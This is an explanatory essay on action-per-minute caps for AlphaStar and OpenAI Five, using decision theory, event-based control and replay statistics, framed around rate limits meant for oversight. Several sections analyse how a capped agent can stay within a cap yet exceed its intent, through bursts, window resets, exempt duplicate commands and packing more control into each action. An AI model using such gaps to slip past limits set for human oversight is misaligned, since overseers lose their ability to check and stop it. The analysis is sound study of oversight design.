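# How game-playing AI spent its actions under speed limits, and what that says about limits meant for oversight

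## What limits were placed on game-playing AI, and why?

An action cap limits how many actions, or commands to its environment, an AI agent may take in a stated period. The best-known caps come from video games. In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and OpenAI built agents that beat professional players at StarCraft II and Dota 2, which people play in real time with a keyboard and mouse. A computer can issue commands far faster than a human hand can, and winning by clicking faster would have shown little about how well the agents played.

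A fairness cap is a limit meant to keep a machine's speed within human range in a contest. The same kind of rule can also serve as an oversight cap, which keeps an agent's actions few or slow enough for people to check them and, if necessary, stop the agent. The games offer some evidence of how a capable agent behaves when its actions are limited. It may waste fewer actions, save them for the moments that decide a game, switch to a different strategy, or play worse.

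### The two games

StarCraft II, published by Blizzard Entertainment, is a war game usually played one against one. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army, scouts the opponent, and loses when all their buildings are gone. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the main account of DeepMind's agent AlphaStar, describes players as balancing economic decisions against the individual control of hundreds of units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. There is nearly always another unit that could use an order, so a player who can give twice as many orders can manage a retreat in one corner of the map while starting a new base in another.

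In Valve's Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team loses when the central structure of its base falls. Each player controls a single character, the hero, while small fighters called creeps march out on their own. A player therefore soon runs out of uses for extra commands, and timing a spell or coordinating five people matters more than the number of clicks. When OpenAI (2018) introduced its agent OpenAI Five, it noted that most single orders, such as a move to some spot, have only a minor effect. OpenAI's version of the game reduced the value of speed a little further. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that they removed the items that let a player control several units at once. They did so for technical convenience rather than fairness.

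### Counting actions

A player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute, or APM, but the number depends on how actions are counted. StarCraft II counts certain commands more than once, so spectators of AlphaStar's first matches saw on-screen figures above the limit DeepMind had set, even though the agent stayed within it by DeepMind's own count. Vinyals and colleagues call the conversion between the two counts non-trivial.

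People also repeat commands. A player may click the same spot four times to send a unit there once, and each click can add to the APM. Effective actions per minute, or EPM, is APM without the commands the game classifies as redundant. It is a better guide to how much a player is doing, but it still counts new orders that achieve nothing.

Both measures are often averaged over a whole game, which can hide bursts (short stretches in which an agent acts much faster than its average). Much of the argument about AlphaStar was about these bursts.

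### Five kinds of limit

The simplest limit caps the number of actions within a fixed period, called a window. AlphaStar had such a limit in 2019, when it anonymously played ordinary ranked players on Battle.net, Blizzard's public matchmaking service. A monitoring layer between the agent and the game let through at most 22 non-duplicate actions per five seconds. In its notice to players, Blizzard instead described caps on effective actions per minute and per second. The two descriptions do not quite match, and only the five-second cap has a published number.

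A designer can also apply several windows at once, as DeepMind did for the December 2018 matches in which AlphaStar first beat professionals. The agent was limited to 600 APM over 5 seconds (50 actions), 400 over 15 seconds (100 actions), 320 over 30 seconds (160 actions) and 300 over 60 seconds (300 actions), and the system dropped any action beyond those limits. This combination allows a short burst of fast actions, up to a cap, but holds the agent to a slower average pace over longer periods.

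OpenAI Five had a fixed interval between decisions rather than a budget of this sort. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second and the agent acted only on every fourth frame, so it had 7.5 chances to act each second, or 450 a minute, and could not save unused ones for later. It averaged 150 to 170 APM. These figures are for one hero, since a separate copy of the neural network controlled each of the five, as five human players would. They also exclude the work of hand-written scripts, which chose the order of purchases and ran the courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes.

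A reaction delay is the time between an event in the game and the agent's first possible response to it. It is independent of the action rate, so an agent can respond late and then issue orders very quickly. AlphaStar's delay had two parts. The first was the fraction of a second it took to pass data back and forth and compute a move. The second was a wait that AlphaStar set with every action by deciding when to observe the game next. Until the wait ended, it could not respond to anything new. In effect, AlphaStar scheduled in advance its no-ops, which are steps on which an agent does nothing.

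The remaining kind of limit restricts what the agent sees. A human player sees one screenful of the map and a small overview in the corner, and has to move the camera to see anything else in detail. The AlphaStar of December 2018 had no such restriction. In the 2019 version, each camera movement counted as an action, so looking around left fewer actions for giving orders. This was only a loose imitation of a human screen. Blizzard told players that AlphaStar could move units only to places within its view, but Vinyals and colleagues write that only certain actions, such as placing a building, needed a target on the screen. The agent could also select any set of its units anywhere on the map. OpenAI Five had no camera. At every step it received all the information available to its team, which a person has to click around to collect.

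| Agent | Limit on actions | As a plain count | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, matches of December 2018 | 600 APM over 5 s, 400 over 15 s, 320 over 30 s, 300 over 60 s; excess actions dropped | 50, 100, 160 and 300 actions | No camera limit |
| AlphaStar, public ladder, 2019 | 22 non-duplicate actions per 5 s | At most 264 non-duplicate actions a minute | Camera-like view |
| OpenAI Five | One decision every fourth frame; theoretical maximum 450 APM, average 150–170 | 7.5 decisions a second for each hero | All information available to the team, at every step |

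AlphaStar's five-second allowance fell from 50 actions to 22, but those numbers don't show the true size of the change. The earlier rule counted every action the agent sent, while the later one counted only non-duplicates, which makes the cut look larger than it was. On the other hand, the later agent had to spend part of its allowance on the camera.

### The case for fairness

DeepMind justified the caps on the grounds that Blizzard designed StarCraft around how fast people can react and click. Removing those constraints, according to Vinyals and colleagues, changes the nature of the game. Earlier StarCraft programs had used tens of thousands of actions per minute or watched the whole map at once, which makes comparison with people difficult and spoils strategies that would otherwise work. The caps therefore served to keep that comparison meaningful as much as to protect opponents.

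DeepMind based the December 2018 limits on statistics from human play and consulted Blizzard and a professional player, Dario "TLO" Wünsch. Under those limits, AlphaStar won all five games against TLO, who was not playing his usual faction, and then all five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, whom DeepMind (2019) called one of the world's strongest players when it announced the results that January. Many viewers were unimpressed by the human-looking averages because they had watched AlphaStar control units in battle with a precision they thought no person could match. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* mostly accepts that superhuman speed and accuracy explain the wins, but warns that the comparison is harder than it looks. Raw APM leaves out how accurately a player clicks, whether the actions happen in combat, and how much effort goes into controlling the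 camera.

The second version addressed some of this. DeepMind (2019) announced in October that AlphaStar now had a camera and stronger limits on its actions, which DeepMind had worked out with TLO. The main paper prints his assessment in full. He said that the agent's control was excellent and precise but not beyond what a human could in theory achieve, and that playing it felt very fair. TLO knew the game exceptionally well and had lost to the earlier version, but by then he was also a member of the team and a co-author of the paper, and he was reporting how the games felt.

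The figures from the public ladder are firmer. By the game's own count, AlphaStar averaged 187 EPM when playing as Protoss, one of the game's three factions, slightly above the human average of 165. Its bursts peaked at 587, well below the human maximum of 1,814. These figures more or less settle the question of speed, but not of precision, which EPM does not measure.

Vinyals and colleagues say they consulted professional players and Blizzard about the match conditions because there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers. Some players reject the premise, including a former semi-professional who called the whole APM debate misguided in a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. The commenter argued that being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very fast,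 so slowing the machine down handicaps it at the skill being tested. This objection has some force against a cap on thinking speed but less against a cap on clicks, since players can know what to do before their hands can do it.

OpenAI Five is a weaker example of a fairness cap than AlphaStar. OpenAI presented the ceiling of 450 actions per minute as a consequence of observing every fourth frame, and did not suggest that it had chosen the number to match what human hands can do. It acknowledged that the agent had advantages, including frame-perfect timing and instant access to data that people must look up. It still judged the competition relatively fair, because human players had learned from its earlier one-against-one agent and adapted to it.

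### The Grok 5 proposal

A more recent proposal set vaguer limits. PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* reports that on 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, the coming model from his company xAI, should play the best human team in 2026 at League of Legends, a five-against-five game much like Dota 2. GameRevolution quotes two conditions. The model would see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with no more than a person's 20/20 vision, and its reaction latency and click rate would be "no faster than human". The reigning champions, T1, accepted through their star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, and a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, offered to discuss it. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* described the exhibition match as scheduled for 2026.

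It has not taken place. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reported from Beijing that Musk had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 and that the model was still not out on 7 December.

If the match had gone ahead, someone would have had to define "no faster than human" as a number of actions over a set period. In November 2026 the official League of Legends esports account posted footage of Faker's screen. 飯田 (2026), in *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に*, describes it as showing 20 camera switches in 7 seconds, which is about 170 a minute, not counting orders to a character. A cap at Faker's fastest seven seconds and a cap at a professional's average pace over a whole game would both fit Musk's wording, but they would allow very different play.

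### Where the actions can go

Any of these limits may take away actions that an agent would otherwise have used. Reallocation occurs when a limit changes which actions the agent takes, when it takes them, or for what purpose. Four forms of reallocation are worth distinguishing because each would leave a different trace in the record of a game.

An agent can drop useless actions, such as repeated clicks, and still follow the same plan. Its effective actions per minute (EPM) then rise as a share of its total actions per minute (APM). AlphaStar had useless actions to drop because it first learned by imitating human replays and picked up the human habit of repeating commands.

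An agent under a cap can also shift its actions in time, taking few while its economy runs smoothly and many in a decisive moment, meaning a stretch of play in which an action changes the chance of winning far more than usual. This would widen the gap between its action rate in bursts and its average rate. But bursts alone are weak evidence of such shifting, because battles call for more orders than quiet periods do, and players with no cap also speed up in them.

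An agent short of actions might prefer an army of a few sturdy units, which needs less steering than a crowd of fragile ones that survive only with constant attention. Such a change of strategy would show in what the agent builds and where it fights, but its clicking could look much the same.

An agent can do more under an action limit by packing more into each action, which is the easiest method to overlook. A single AlphaStar action specifies what to do, where to do it, and which of the agent's units should do it, from one unit to the entire army. Two agents with the same number of actions per minute (APM) may therefore exert very different amounts of control over the game, and counting their actions won't reveal the difference. OpenAI Five had much less room for this because each copy of the network controlled only one hero.

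A capped agent may not reallocate its actions at all and may just lose more often. If a filter discards an agent's surplus commands and the agent goes on playing exactly as before, that isn't reallocation either. Vinyals and colleagues write that their cap "introduces an action economy that requires actions to be prioritized". That is a reasonable description of what such a rule requires, but whether the cap caused AlphaStar to prioritise is an empirical question. The direct way to answer it is an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system and measures the effect. In this case, it would mean training the same agent with and without the cap and comparing how the two versions use their actions.

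## Why should a limited agent be expected to choose its moments?

Decision theory gives a reason to expect an agent with capped actions to choose them carefully, though the cap alone doesn't make it careful. Suppose the agent maximises its expected reward, which in a StarCraft II match is roughly its chance of winning. Under a cap, each action it uses now is one it can't use later, so it should act only when acting now is worth more than the later action it gives up.

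### The price of an action

Let s be the state of the game, meaning everything about the present that affects what can happen next, and let a be an action available in that state. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve through trial and reward, Q(s,a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. Q(s,no-op) is the same quantity for doing nothing at this step. An agent with no limit should act whenever Q(s,a) is larger than Q(s,no-op), however small the difference.

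Now give the agent a budget of n actions, and write V(s,n) for the most reward it can expect from state s with n actions left. Doing nothing leaves it with n, while acting leaves it with n − 1. Imagine for a moment that the present action were free, so that the agent still had n afterwards, and let Q(s,a) be the value of acting on that assumption. In reality the agent continues with one action fewer, which costs it

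λ = the expected value of V(s′,n) − V(s′,n−1),

where s′ is the state that follows the action. So λ (lambda) is the price of using up one action, or what that action would have earned later. Acting is really worth Q(s,a) − λ, and the agent should act only if this exceeds Q(s,no-op). Rearranged, the condition is

Q(s,a) − Q(s,no-op) > λ.

The value of saving an action, λ, is never negative, because an agent can always leave a spare action unused. It is zero if the agent has more actions than it could use, and the agent should then act as it would with no limit. Otherwise, λ changes during play. Suppose an agent has one action left and two chances to use it. Acting now is worth 3. Acting at the next chance will be worth 10 with a probability of 30% and 1 otherwise, which is 3.7 on average. λ is therefore 3.7, and the agent should wait, even though it has a 70% chance of getting only 1. At the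 last chance, λ drops to zero, so any gain justifies acting.

In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this rule for agents that lose some reward each time they act. One part of their agent proposes actions, and another blocks any whose expected gain is smaller than that loss. To impose a hard cap, they add the number of remaining actions to the state and replace the reward with a large penalty if that number falls below zero. The best policy then depends on how many actions remain as well as on the situation.

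Designers often use a single fixed λ instead, which suits a budget that only has to hold on average. They penalize the agent by λ for each action and raise λ until the agent's average use fits the budget. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for software assistants that must decide when to step in, treats λ this way, as the "shadow price" of a budget. It says that when certain mathematical conditions fail, the rule gives only a candidate policy, whose total use of the budget needs a separate check. A fixed λ also can't guarantee that an agent stays under a hard cap like AlphaStar's, because an unusually eventful game may offer more actions worth over λ than the cap allows.

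Every action counts the same under the rule, whatever it does, so an agent that follows the rule will prefer ordering the whole army to ordering one unit wherever the larger order does more good. The theory therefore predicts that the agent will do more with each action as well as time its actions better.

### Ten opportunities

An agent that chooses its actions well can keep most of their value under a limit. In a made-up example, an agent meets ten opportunities in a game, each of which takes one action. They are worth 10, 8, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, or 29 in total. If the agent is limited to five actions and picks the best five opportunities, it keeps 26, or 90% of the total. If a filter instead drops five of the ten at random, the agent keeps 14.5 on average, or 50%.

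| Budget | Value kept by choosing the best | Average value kept if actions are dropped at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (34%) | 2.9 (10%) |
| 2 | 18 (62%) | 5.8 (20%) |
| 3 | 23 (79%) | 8.7 (30%) |
| 5 | 26 (90%) | 14.5 (50%) |
| 8 | 28.5 (98%) | 23.2 (80%) |

With five actions, λ is 1. The agent takes an opportunity worth 2, skips one worth 0.5, and has one action left for the three worth exactly 1. With two actions, any λ between 5 and 8 selects the right pair. The agent loses 3 points when its budget falls from ten actions to five, and another 8 when it falls from five to two, because it has already given up the least valuable opportunities.

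The gain from choosing depends on how unequal the values are. If each of the ten opportunities were worth 2.9, the total would still be 29, but any five would provide half of it, so choosing would gain nothing. Values that fall evenly from 10 to 1 are an intermediate case, in which the best five provide 73% of the total and the best two provide 35%. A cap should therefore do little harm in a game with a few decisive moments, provided the agent can recognise them, and more harm in a game that a player wins through steady small improvements.

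In the example, the agent sees all ten values before it chooses. In a real game, opportunities arrive one at a time and the agent has to guess whether a better one is coming, so 26 is the most it could gain with a budget of five. The opportunities in a game also affect one another. Half of a retreat may be worth nothing without the orders that complete it, so an agent may need to judge a group of actions together.

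### What a window lets an agent save

The example used one budget for the whole game. AlphaStar's allowance of actions refilled as time passed, and how far ahead an agent can usefully save actions depends on the length of the window each cap covers. The calculations below assume rolling windows, which always cover the most recent seconds of play.

Under the December 2018 limits (50 actions in 5 seconds, 100 in 15, 160 in 30 and 300 in 60), an agent that had not acted for a minute could take 10 actions a second for ten seconds before the 15-second limit stopped it. That is twice the maximum sustained rate of 300 a minute. If it had spent the previous minute at a steady 180 actions a minute, the same burst could last a little under eight seconds. If it had spent that minute at a steady 300, it could not speed up, because each new action would have to wait for an old one to drop out of the 60-second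 count. Acting less beforehand thus allowed a longer burst, but ten minutes of inactivity allowed no more than one minute did.

Under the 2019 limit of 22 non-duplicate actions per five seconds, unused actions do not accumulate, so an agent that has been idle for a minute has the same allowance as one that has been idle for five seconds. The limit has no rule about spacing within the window, so an agent may take all 22 actions at once. Taking them within one second is a rate of 1,320 a minute, five times the 264 a minute that the limit allows over longer periods. A monitoring layer that reset its count every five seconds, instead of using a rolling window, would permit 22 actions just before the reset and 22 more just after.

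These differences change λ. Under the 60-second limit, an action in a quiet moment could leave the agent one order short in a battle most of a minute later, so λ was above zero well before any fighting began. Under the five-second limit, λ depends only on what might happen in the next five seconds. With no enemy near, it is close to zero, and the agent has almost no reason to avoid useless clicks. The theory therefore predicts that the agent will choose its actions carefully during a battle but won't be especially sparing with them beforehand.

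OpenAI Five could not save unused chances to act, so using one did not reduce how many it had later. The limit therefore gave it no reason to hold back for a better moment, and it only had to choose the best action for each step.

### Acting when needed and acting on a schedule

Control engineers have worked out a simple case of this problem exactly. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares two ways of holding a randomly drifting quantity near zero. One controller corrects the quantity at fixed intervals. The other monitors it and acts only when it has drifted a set distance from zero, a method called event-based sampling.

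In the simplest case, random disturbances push the quantity x up and down, and a correction returns it to zero at once. The variance of x (its average squared distance from zero) grows in proportion to the time since the last correction. If a controller acts every h seconds, the variance rises from 0 to h between corrections and averages h/2. The event-based controller acts when x is a distance d from zero in either direction, which takes d² seconds on average. The two controllers therefore act equally often on average when d² equals h. The event-based controller then has an average variance of d²/6, or h/6, which is one third of the other controller's.

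The 1999 paper also gives a larger factor, 4.7, from a comparison with a conventional periodic controller, which applies a steady correction between samples instead of an instant reset. Åström and Bernhardsson checked how much of that gain came from the instant resets and concluded that most of it came from the timing. The factor of 3 is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit of choosing one's moments. Since variance is proportional to the time between corrections, a factor of 3 also means that an event-based controller can match a periodic one's variance with a third of the actions.

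*Intermittent Redesign of Analog Controllers via the Youla Parameter* (2015) suggests that an event-based controller gains by responding to what the disturbance has actually done, whereas a fixed schedule reflects only what disturbances do on average. Sometimes x drifts back towards zero on its own, and the event-based controller saves an action the periodic one would have taken.

Later work ties this result to the threshold rule. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2017) assigns a penalty ρ to each sample and shows that the best controller acts when the penalty for leaving the error alone exceeds the penalty for starting again from zero by ρ. This is the inequality above in different symbols. For the single drifting quantity, *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* proves that no other event-triggered controller with the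 same average rate can do better.

The factor of 3 depends on assumptions that don't hold in a game. Åström and Bernhardsson's controller sees x exactly and continuously, and watching uses up none of its corrections. Those corrections are instant and can be of any size, and no opponent is trying to mislead it. Its limit applies to its average rate of correction, not to each five-second window. In 2019, AlphaStar had to use actions to look around, and it could miss an event that needed a response during a wait it had set for itself.

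Some of these assumptions matter less than others. Cervin and Johannesson (2008), in *Sporadic Control of Scalar Systems with Delay, Jitter and Measurement Noise*, added a minimum gap between corrections, late corrections and imperfect measurements, and the event-based controller kept its advantage. They also found that when a controller can take measurements more often than it can act, ignoring small errors improves its accuracy even if there is no penalty for acting. Each correction locks the controller out for a while, so fixing a trivial error can stop it from responding to a serious one. An agent fighting a battle under AlphaStar's five-second cap is in much the same position.

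The number of quantities to control matters more. Thelander Andrén and colleagues extend the drifting quantity to n dimensions and find that the advantage over a fixed schedule lies between 1 + 2/n and 3. With ten equally important quantities, it is only 1.2. The total of many independent errors grows at a fairly steady pace, so a controller that waits until the total is large ends up acting at nearly regular intervals anyway. The advantage approaches 3 again when one quantity matters far more than the rest, much as choosing helped in the ten-opportunity example because three values dominated. A StarCraft player has hundreds of units to manage, so we should not expect a factor of 3 in the game, though the direction of the result is more likely to carry over than its size.

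### When the prediction fails

The threshold rule describes the best policy, but an agent may not have learned it. The agent may be unable to see how much of its budget is left. In Mguni and colleagues' proof, the best choice depends on the remaining count, so an agent without that number can at best follow a rule that suits a typical count. AlphaStar had the information to work out the count, because Vinyals and colleagues fed the network its own past actions from the start of the game, but it may not have learned to do so. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that even language-model agents told their remaining budget at every turn often overspent unless training penalised it.

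An agent may also face the cap only after training. It then had no reason to learn to save actions for better opportunities, and a filter that discards actions over the cap keeps whichever come first. This can be worse than dropping actions at random. If the ten opportunities arrive in order from least to most valuable, an agent that takes each as it comes uses its five actions on those worth 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 1, and gets 3 points out of 29.

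*Q-Learning Lagrange Policies for Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2021) reports a related failure in a planning problem where an agent looks after many processes but can act on only some of them. In one experiment, some processes stayed in good condition for several rounds after a single action, while others needed a new action every round. When actions were scarce, it made sense to use them on the processes where their effects lasted. Algorithms that took the budget into account learned to do this, but learning that ignored the budget and how much of it each action used settled on a policy far from the best.

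Imitation can also affect when an agent acts. After its first stage of training, on human replays, AlphaStar received a penalty whenever its action probabilities departed from those of the policy learned in that stage. If the penalty for dropping a human habit is larger than the value of the action saved, the agent keeps the habit even if it is useless. Some human habits do use actions well, though. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) points out that top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400 APM, while an agent that acts on every second frame of a console game reaches 1,800. It concludes that people act "only when it is truly necessary". That is too generous, since players often repeat clicks, but people clearly do direct much of their effort to where the fighting is. An agent that copied them would speed up in battles without having learned what it gives up by using an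 action. A burst of actions at the right moment is therefore equally consistent with the threshold rule and with plain imitation.

The remaining obstacle is estimating Q(s,a) − Q(s,no-op), which the rule requires. In a game with thousands of actions and a single result at the end, most of these differences are tiny and hard to learn. Firoiu and colleagues suggest that letting an agent decline to act could help, because it is easier to work out which actions earned the reward when there are fewer of them.

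The differences in value that are hardest for a limited agent to see matter least. In the ten-opportunity example, an agent that recognises the three largest values and guesses among the others earns about 24.7 points with a budget of five, or 85% of the total. With a budget of two, it has to choose among the three largest, and if it can't rank them, it averages about 15.3 points instead of the 18 it would earn with perfect judgement.

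## Did limited agents waste fewer actions?

By the game's own count of effective actions, the AlphaStar that played on the public ladder in 2019 wasted a much smaller share of its actions than human players did. This doesn't show that caps make agents less wasteful, because AlphaStar differed from humans in many ways besides having a cap. A fair test would compare it with an uncapped AlphaStar, but no effective-action figures are known for one.

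### The ladder figures

*DSGBench* (2025), a set of tests for language-model agents that includes StarCraft II, reports APM and EPM separately. Dividing EPM by APM gives the share of actions that were effective:

effective share = EPM / APM = effective actions / all actions.

Vinyals and colleagues give both averages for the final version of AlphaStar and for humans in each of the game's three factions. The last two columns below follow from those averages.

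| Player | APM | EPM | Effective share | Redundant actions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, Terran | 200 | 183 | 92% | 17 |
| Humans, Terran | 260 | 174 | 67% | 86 |
| AlphaStar, Protoss | 205 | 187 | 91% | 18 |
| Humans, Protoss | 234 | 165 | 71% | 69 |
| AlphaStar, Zerg | 259 | 211 | 81% | 48 |
| Humans, Zerg | 317 | 205 | 65% | 112 |

AlphaStar took between 12% and 23% fewer actions than the humans, yet between 3% and 13% more effective ones.

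The APM and EPM averages come from separate charts, so the shares are valid only if both charts describe the same games. They very probably do, because both cover the final version of AlphaStar, which played 30 ladder games with each faction, and the maximum for human Protoss players is 1,814 in both. Vinyals and colleagues don't say whether they grouped the humans by their own faction or by the one AlphaStar was playing. The main result holds either way, since AlphaStar's lowest share (81%) is above the highest human share (71%).

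The gap is smaller at high speed. The charts also give the rate that each player exceeded only 0.1% of the time. At that level, EPM divided by APM is 88%, 94% and 80% for AlphaStar's Terran, Protoss and Zerg play, against 85%, 81% and 76% for humans. These ratios are rough, because a player's highest APM and highest EPM may come from different moments, but they suggest that people do much of their redundant clicking when little is happening. Many players click rapidly from the first seconds of a game to warm up their hands, which lowers their average share of effective actions but doesn't hurt them in battle.

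### What the game treats as redundant

Selecting a unit that is already selected raises a player's actions per minute (APM) but not their effective actions per minute (EPM). The *Actions per Minute* page on Liquipedia, an esports wiki, discusses similar tools for the first StarCraft and calls the idea of redundant commands a strong assumption, because it supposes that there is one effective way to handle the game. A player who reselects a group to check its health learns something, even if the click has no effect in the game.

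EPM can also overcount decisions. The maximum for human Zerg players is 4,166 effective actions per minute, or 69 a second, which is more decisions than anyone makes. Rapid key presses probably explain it. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later study of agents trained on recorded games, notes that players can issue identical commands more than once in one step of the game's clock, which advances 22.4 times a second. The Zerg maximum is equivalent to about three commands per step.

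### Why the peaks exceed the cap

AlphaStar was limited to 22 non-duplicate actions per five seconds, or 264 a minute, but its APM peaked at 621 as Protoss, 755 as Terran and 1,192 as Zerg. It could exceed 264 APM without breaking the cap because the game counted actions differently from the cap.

StarCraft II counts an order with a target, such as an attack, as two actions, and an order without one, such as training a unit, as one. It doesn't count camera movements, although each one used one of the 22 actions AlphaStar was allowed every five seconds. If all 22 were attack orders, the game would report 528 APM.

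Repeats probably account for the rest. Every AlphaStar action specified whether to issue it more than once, and *AlphaStar Unplugged* gives the maximum as four times in one step. If the 2019 agent had the same maximum, 22 attack orders could register as 176 actions in five seconds, or 2,112 APM, while still counting as 22 under the cap. The Zerg peak is well below that. Zerg players also have more reason to repeat orders, because they often hatch many identical units at once.

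This arithmetic assumes that the published peaks are averages over five seconds, like the current APM that the game displays in replays. If the interval was shorter, a burst of different orders could have produced the same peaks without any repeats.

Duplicate orders can be useful. Four identical orders to train a unit can produce four units, though repeating an order to move a unit adds nothing. The cap exempted both kinds of repeat. AlphaStar's peak EPM was 571 as Terran, 587 as Protoss and 823 as Zerg, all above the 528 that attack orders could reach without repeats. Some of its exempt repeats were therefore probably useful, and the cap was looser than "264 a minute" suggests.

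### Whether the cap was the cause

The cap probably doesn't explain AlphaStar's high effective share, because it didn't count duplicate clicks. The penalty for a repeated click, λ, was therefore zero, and the cap gave AlphaStar no reason to stop clicking the same spot four times.

The cap gave the agent a reason to avoid needless camera movements and pointless new orders, but avoiding them would not have raised the share of its actions counted as effective. Neither APM nor EPM includes camera movements, and the game usually counts a pointless new order as effective. The cap could have raised the share only by discouraging commands that the game counted as redundant but the monitoring layer did not detect as duplicates, such as a second move order to almost the same place.

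AlphaStar also had actions to spare for much of the game. It waited 370 milliseconds on average before observing the game again, which allows about 160 decisions a minute, so the cap of 264 could affect it only in busier stretches. Vinyals and colleagues found that the cap did not affect the strength of the version trained only to imitate people.

A simpler explanation is the difference in interfaces. To move an army, a person has to select it, usually by pressing a number key assigned to that group, and then click on a destination. People press these keys more often than the order requires, partly because a double press moves the camera to the group. AlphaStar specifies the units in the order itself, so it doesn't use group keys. It also has no mouse, so it can't misclick.

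Suppose a person presses a group key three times and then orders an attack. The game counts five actions, three for the selections and two for the attack. If it counts two of the selections as redundant, 60% of the actions are effective. AlphaStar could give the same order, with the same result, in one action. The game would count that as two actions, both effective, so the share would be 100%.

AlphaStar could not have learned to repeat selections from people, because it received the human replays in the same format it used for its own actions, and that format has no separate command for selecting units. It could have learned to repeat orders from the replays.

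Later training may also have removed some of the repeated orders. After each action, AlphaStar had to wait before it could observe the game again, so a useless action wasted a little time even when it didn't count toward the cap. But the penalty for departing from human play encouraged it to keep them, and the published averages don't show which effect was larger.

Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different caps, but they reported how strong those agents were, not how many of their actions were effective. The replays they published of all AlphaStar's ladder games allow another comparison, because they include 30 games with each faction by the version trained only on human replays. If about 90% of that version's actions were effective, the interface is the likely explanation for the high share. If the share was nearer the human 70%, later training removed the waste, though the cap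 might not be the reason.

### Redundant clicking in the 2018 version

Redundant clicking had been a more visible problem in the matches of December 2018. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), gave the agent's average as 277 APM, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind attributed the agent's lower rate partly to its imitation of human play. TLO's figure was a poor benchmark because his rapid-fire keys and his way of assigning units to groups had inflated it, as DeepMind explained in a note added five days later. DeepMind also acknowledged in the note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

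Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, confirmed in a public Q&A after the matches that the agents often clicked redundantly, and he traced the habit to imitation learning. He had seen them repeat move orders, give unnecessary commands to workers that were mining, and flick the camera around early in the game. He also agreed that AlphaStar's EPM was substantially lower than its APM but gave no figure, so it is unclear how much the waste fell between the 2018 and 2019 versions.

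Aleksi Pietikäinen argued in an essay that DeepMind set such a generous cap because of this habit. Under a strict cap, useless clicks would have used up the agent's budget and left too few actions for fighting. In Pietikäinen's account, the generous cap let AlphaStar build its strategies on bursts of control that no person could match.

Parts of this argument are well documented. AlphaStar learned redundant clicking from people and still did it when it played the professionals, and its bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded theirs. The 2018 cap counted repeated commands, so the clicking used up some of the allowed actions. But there is no such record of DeepMind trying a more human limit and finding that the agent couldn't play under it. Pietikäinen introduces that claim with "I suspect", in a passage quoted by Boing Boing, a website that reported on the essay.

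DeepMind based the cap on human statistics, which could have made it too generous even if no stricter limit had been tried and failed. On the 2019 ladder, roughly a third of human actions were redundant. A cap based on people's total APM counts those redundant actions, so an agent that wastes fewer actions can give more useful orders within the same limit.

One of Vinyals's answers gives Pietikäinen some support. Vinyals said that early agents trained with very low APM did not "micro" at all, meaning they did not closely control individual units in battle. Useless clicks could have used up their limited actions, as Pietikäinen's explanation requires. But the agents might instead have spent those actions on building an economy because that was a better use of them, and Vinyals did not say which had happened.

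A single click can't be both useless and superhumanly effective, as some readers objected, but an agent can waste actions in quiet periods and use them well in a fight. A cap high enough to tolerate the waste would leave plenty of room for effective bursts. The objection matters more for judging how fast AlphaStar really was, because any redundant clicks during a battle would have inflated the APM figures that alarmed viewers.

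The weakest part of Pietikäinen's argument is the claim that DeepMind couldn't stop the agent from repeating commands. It could have filtered repeated commands out of the training replays, or given the agent a small penalty for every action. By 2019, only 8% or 9% of AlphaStar's actions as Terran and Protoss were redundant. The new cap also removed the conflict Pietikäinen had described, whether or not DeepMind intended it to. Once duplicates no longer counted toward the limit, they couldn't crowd out useful orders, and DeepMind could tighten the limit without first getting rid of them.

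## Did they save actions for decisive moments?

AlphaStar acted fastest in battle, where extra actions helped most, but no published measurement shows whether it held actions back beforehand. Rick Korzekwa, who wrote AI Impacts' 2019 comparison of AlphaStar with human players, claimed that it did.

### The replay analysis

Korzekwa studied the five games that AlphaStar won against MaNa in December 2018, along with 15 tournament games between professionals. To find fast players, he asked users of Reddit's StarCraft forum for names, then searched a replay archive for tournament matches with at least one of them. He found 51 files but didn't use them all, because some were too old to open and others repeated players, maps or faction pairings he already had. He stopped when the data seemed sufficient.

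A replay file lists every command each player gave. Korzekwa used a program called Scelight to graph each player's APM in five-second bins and noted the three highest peaks. He then watched those moments in the game and judged by eye whether the player was mainly fighting. He also recorded two to four five-second stretches of combat for each player, so that about half of his sample came strictly from battles.

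In the second game, MaNa had the higher average and peak APM, but he peaked early, while switching between hotkeys for his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar peaked near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game. It kept its army together as it moved into MaNa's base, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable defenders, and used an ability that lifts enemy units off the ground and disables them. It also gave a few orders to keep production going at home.

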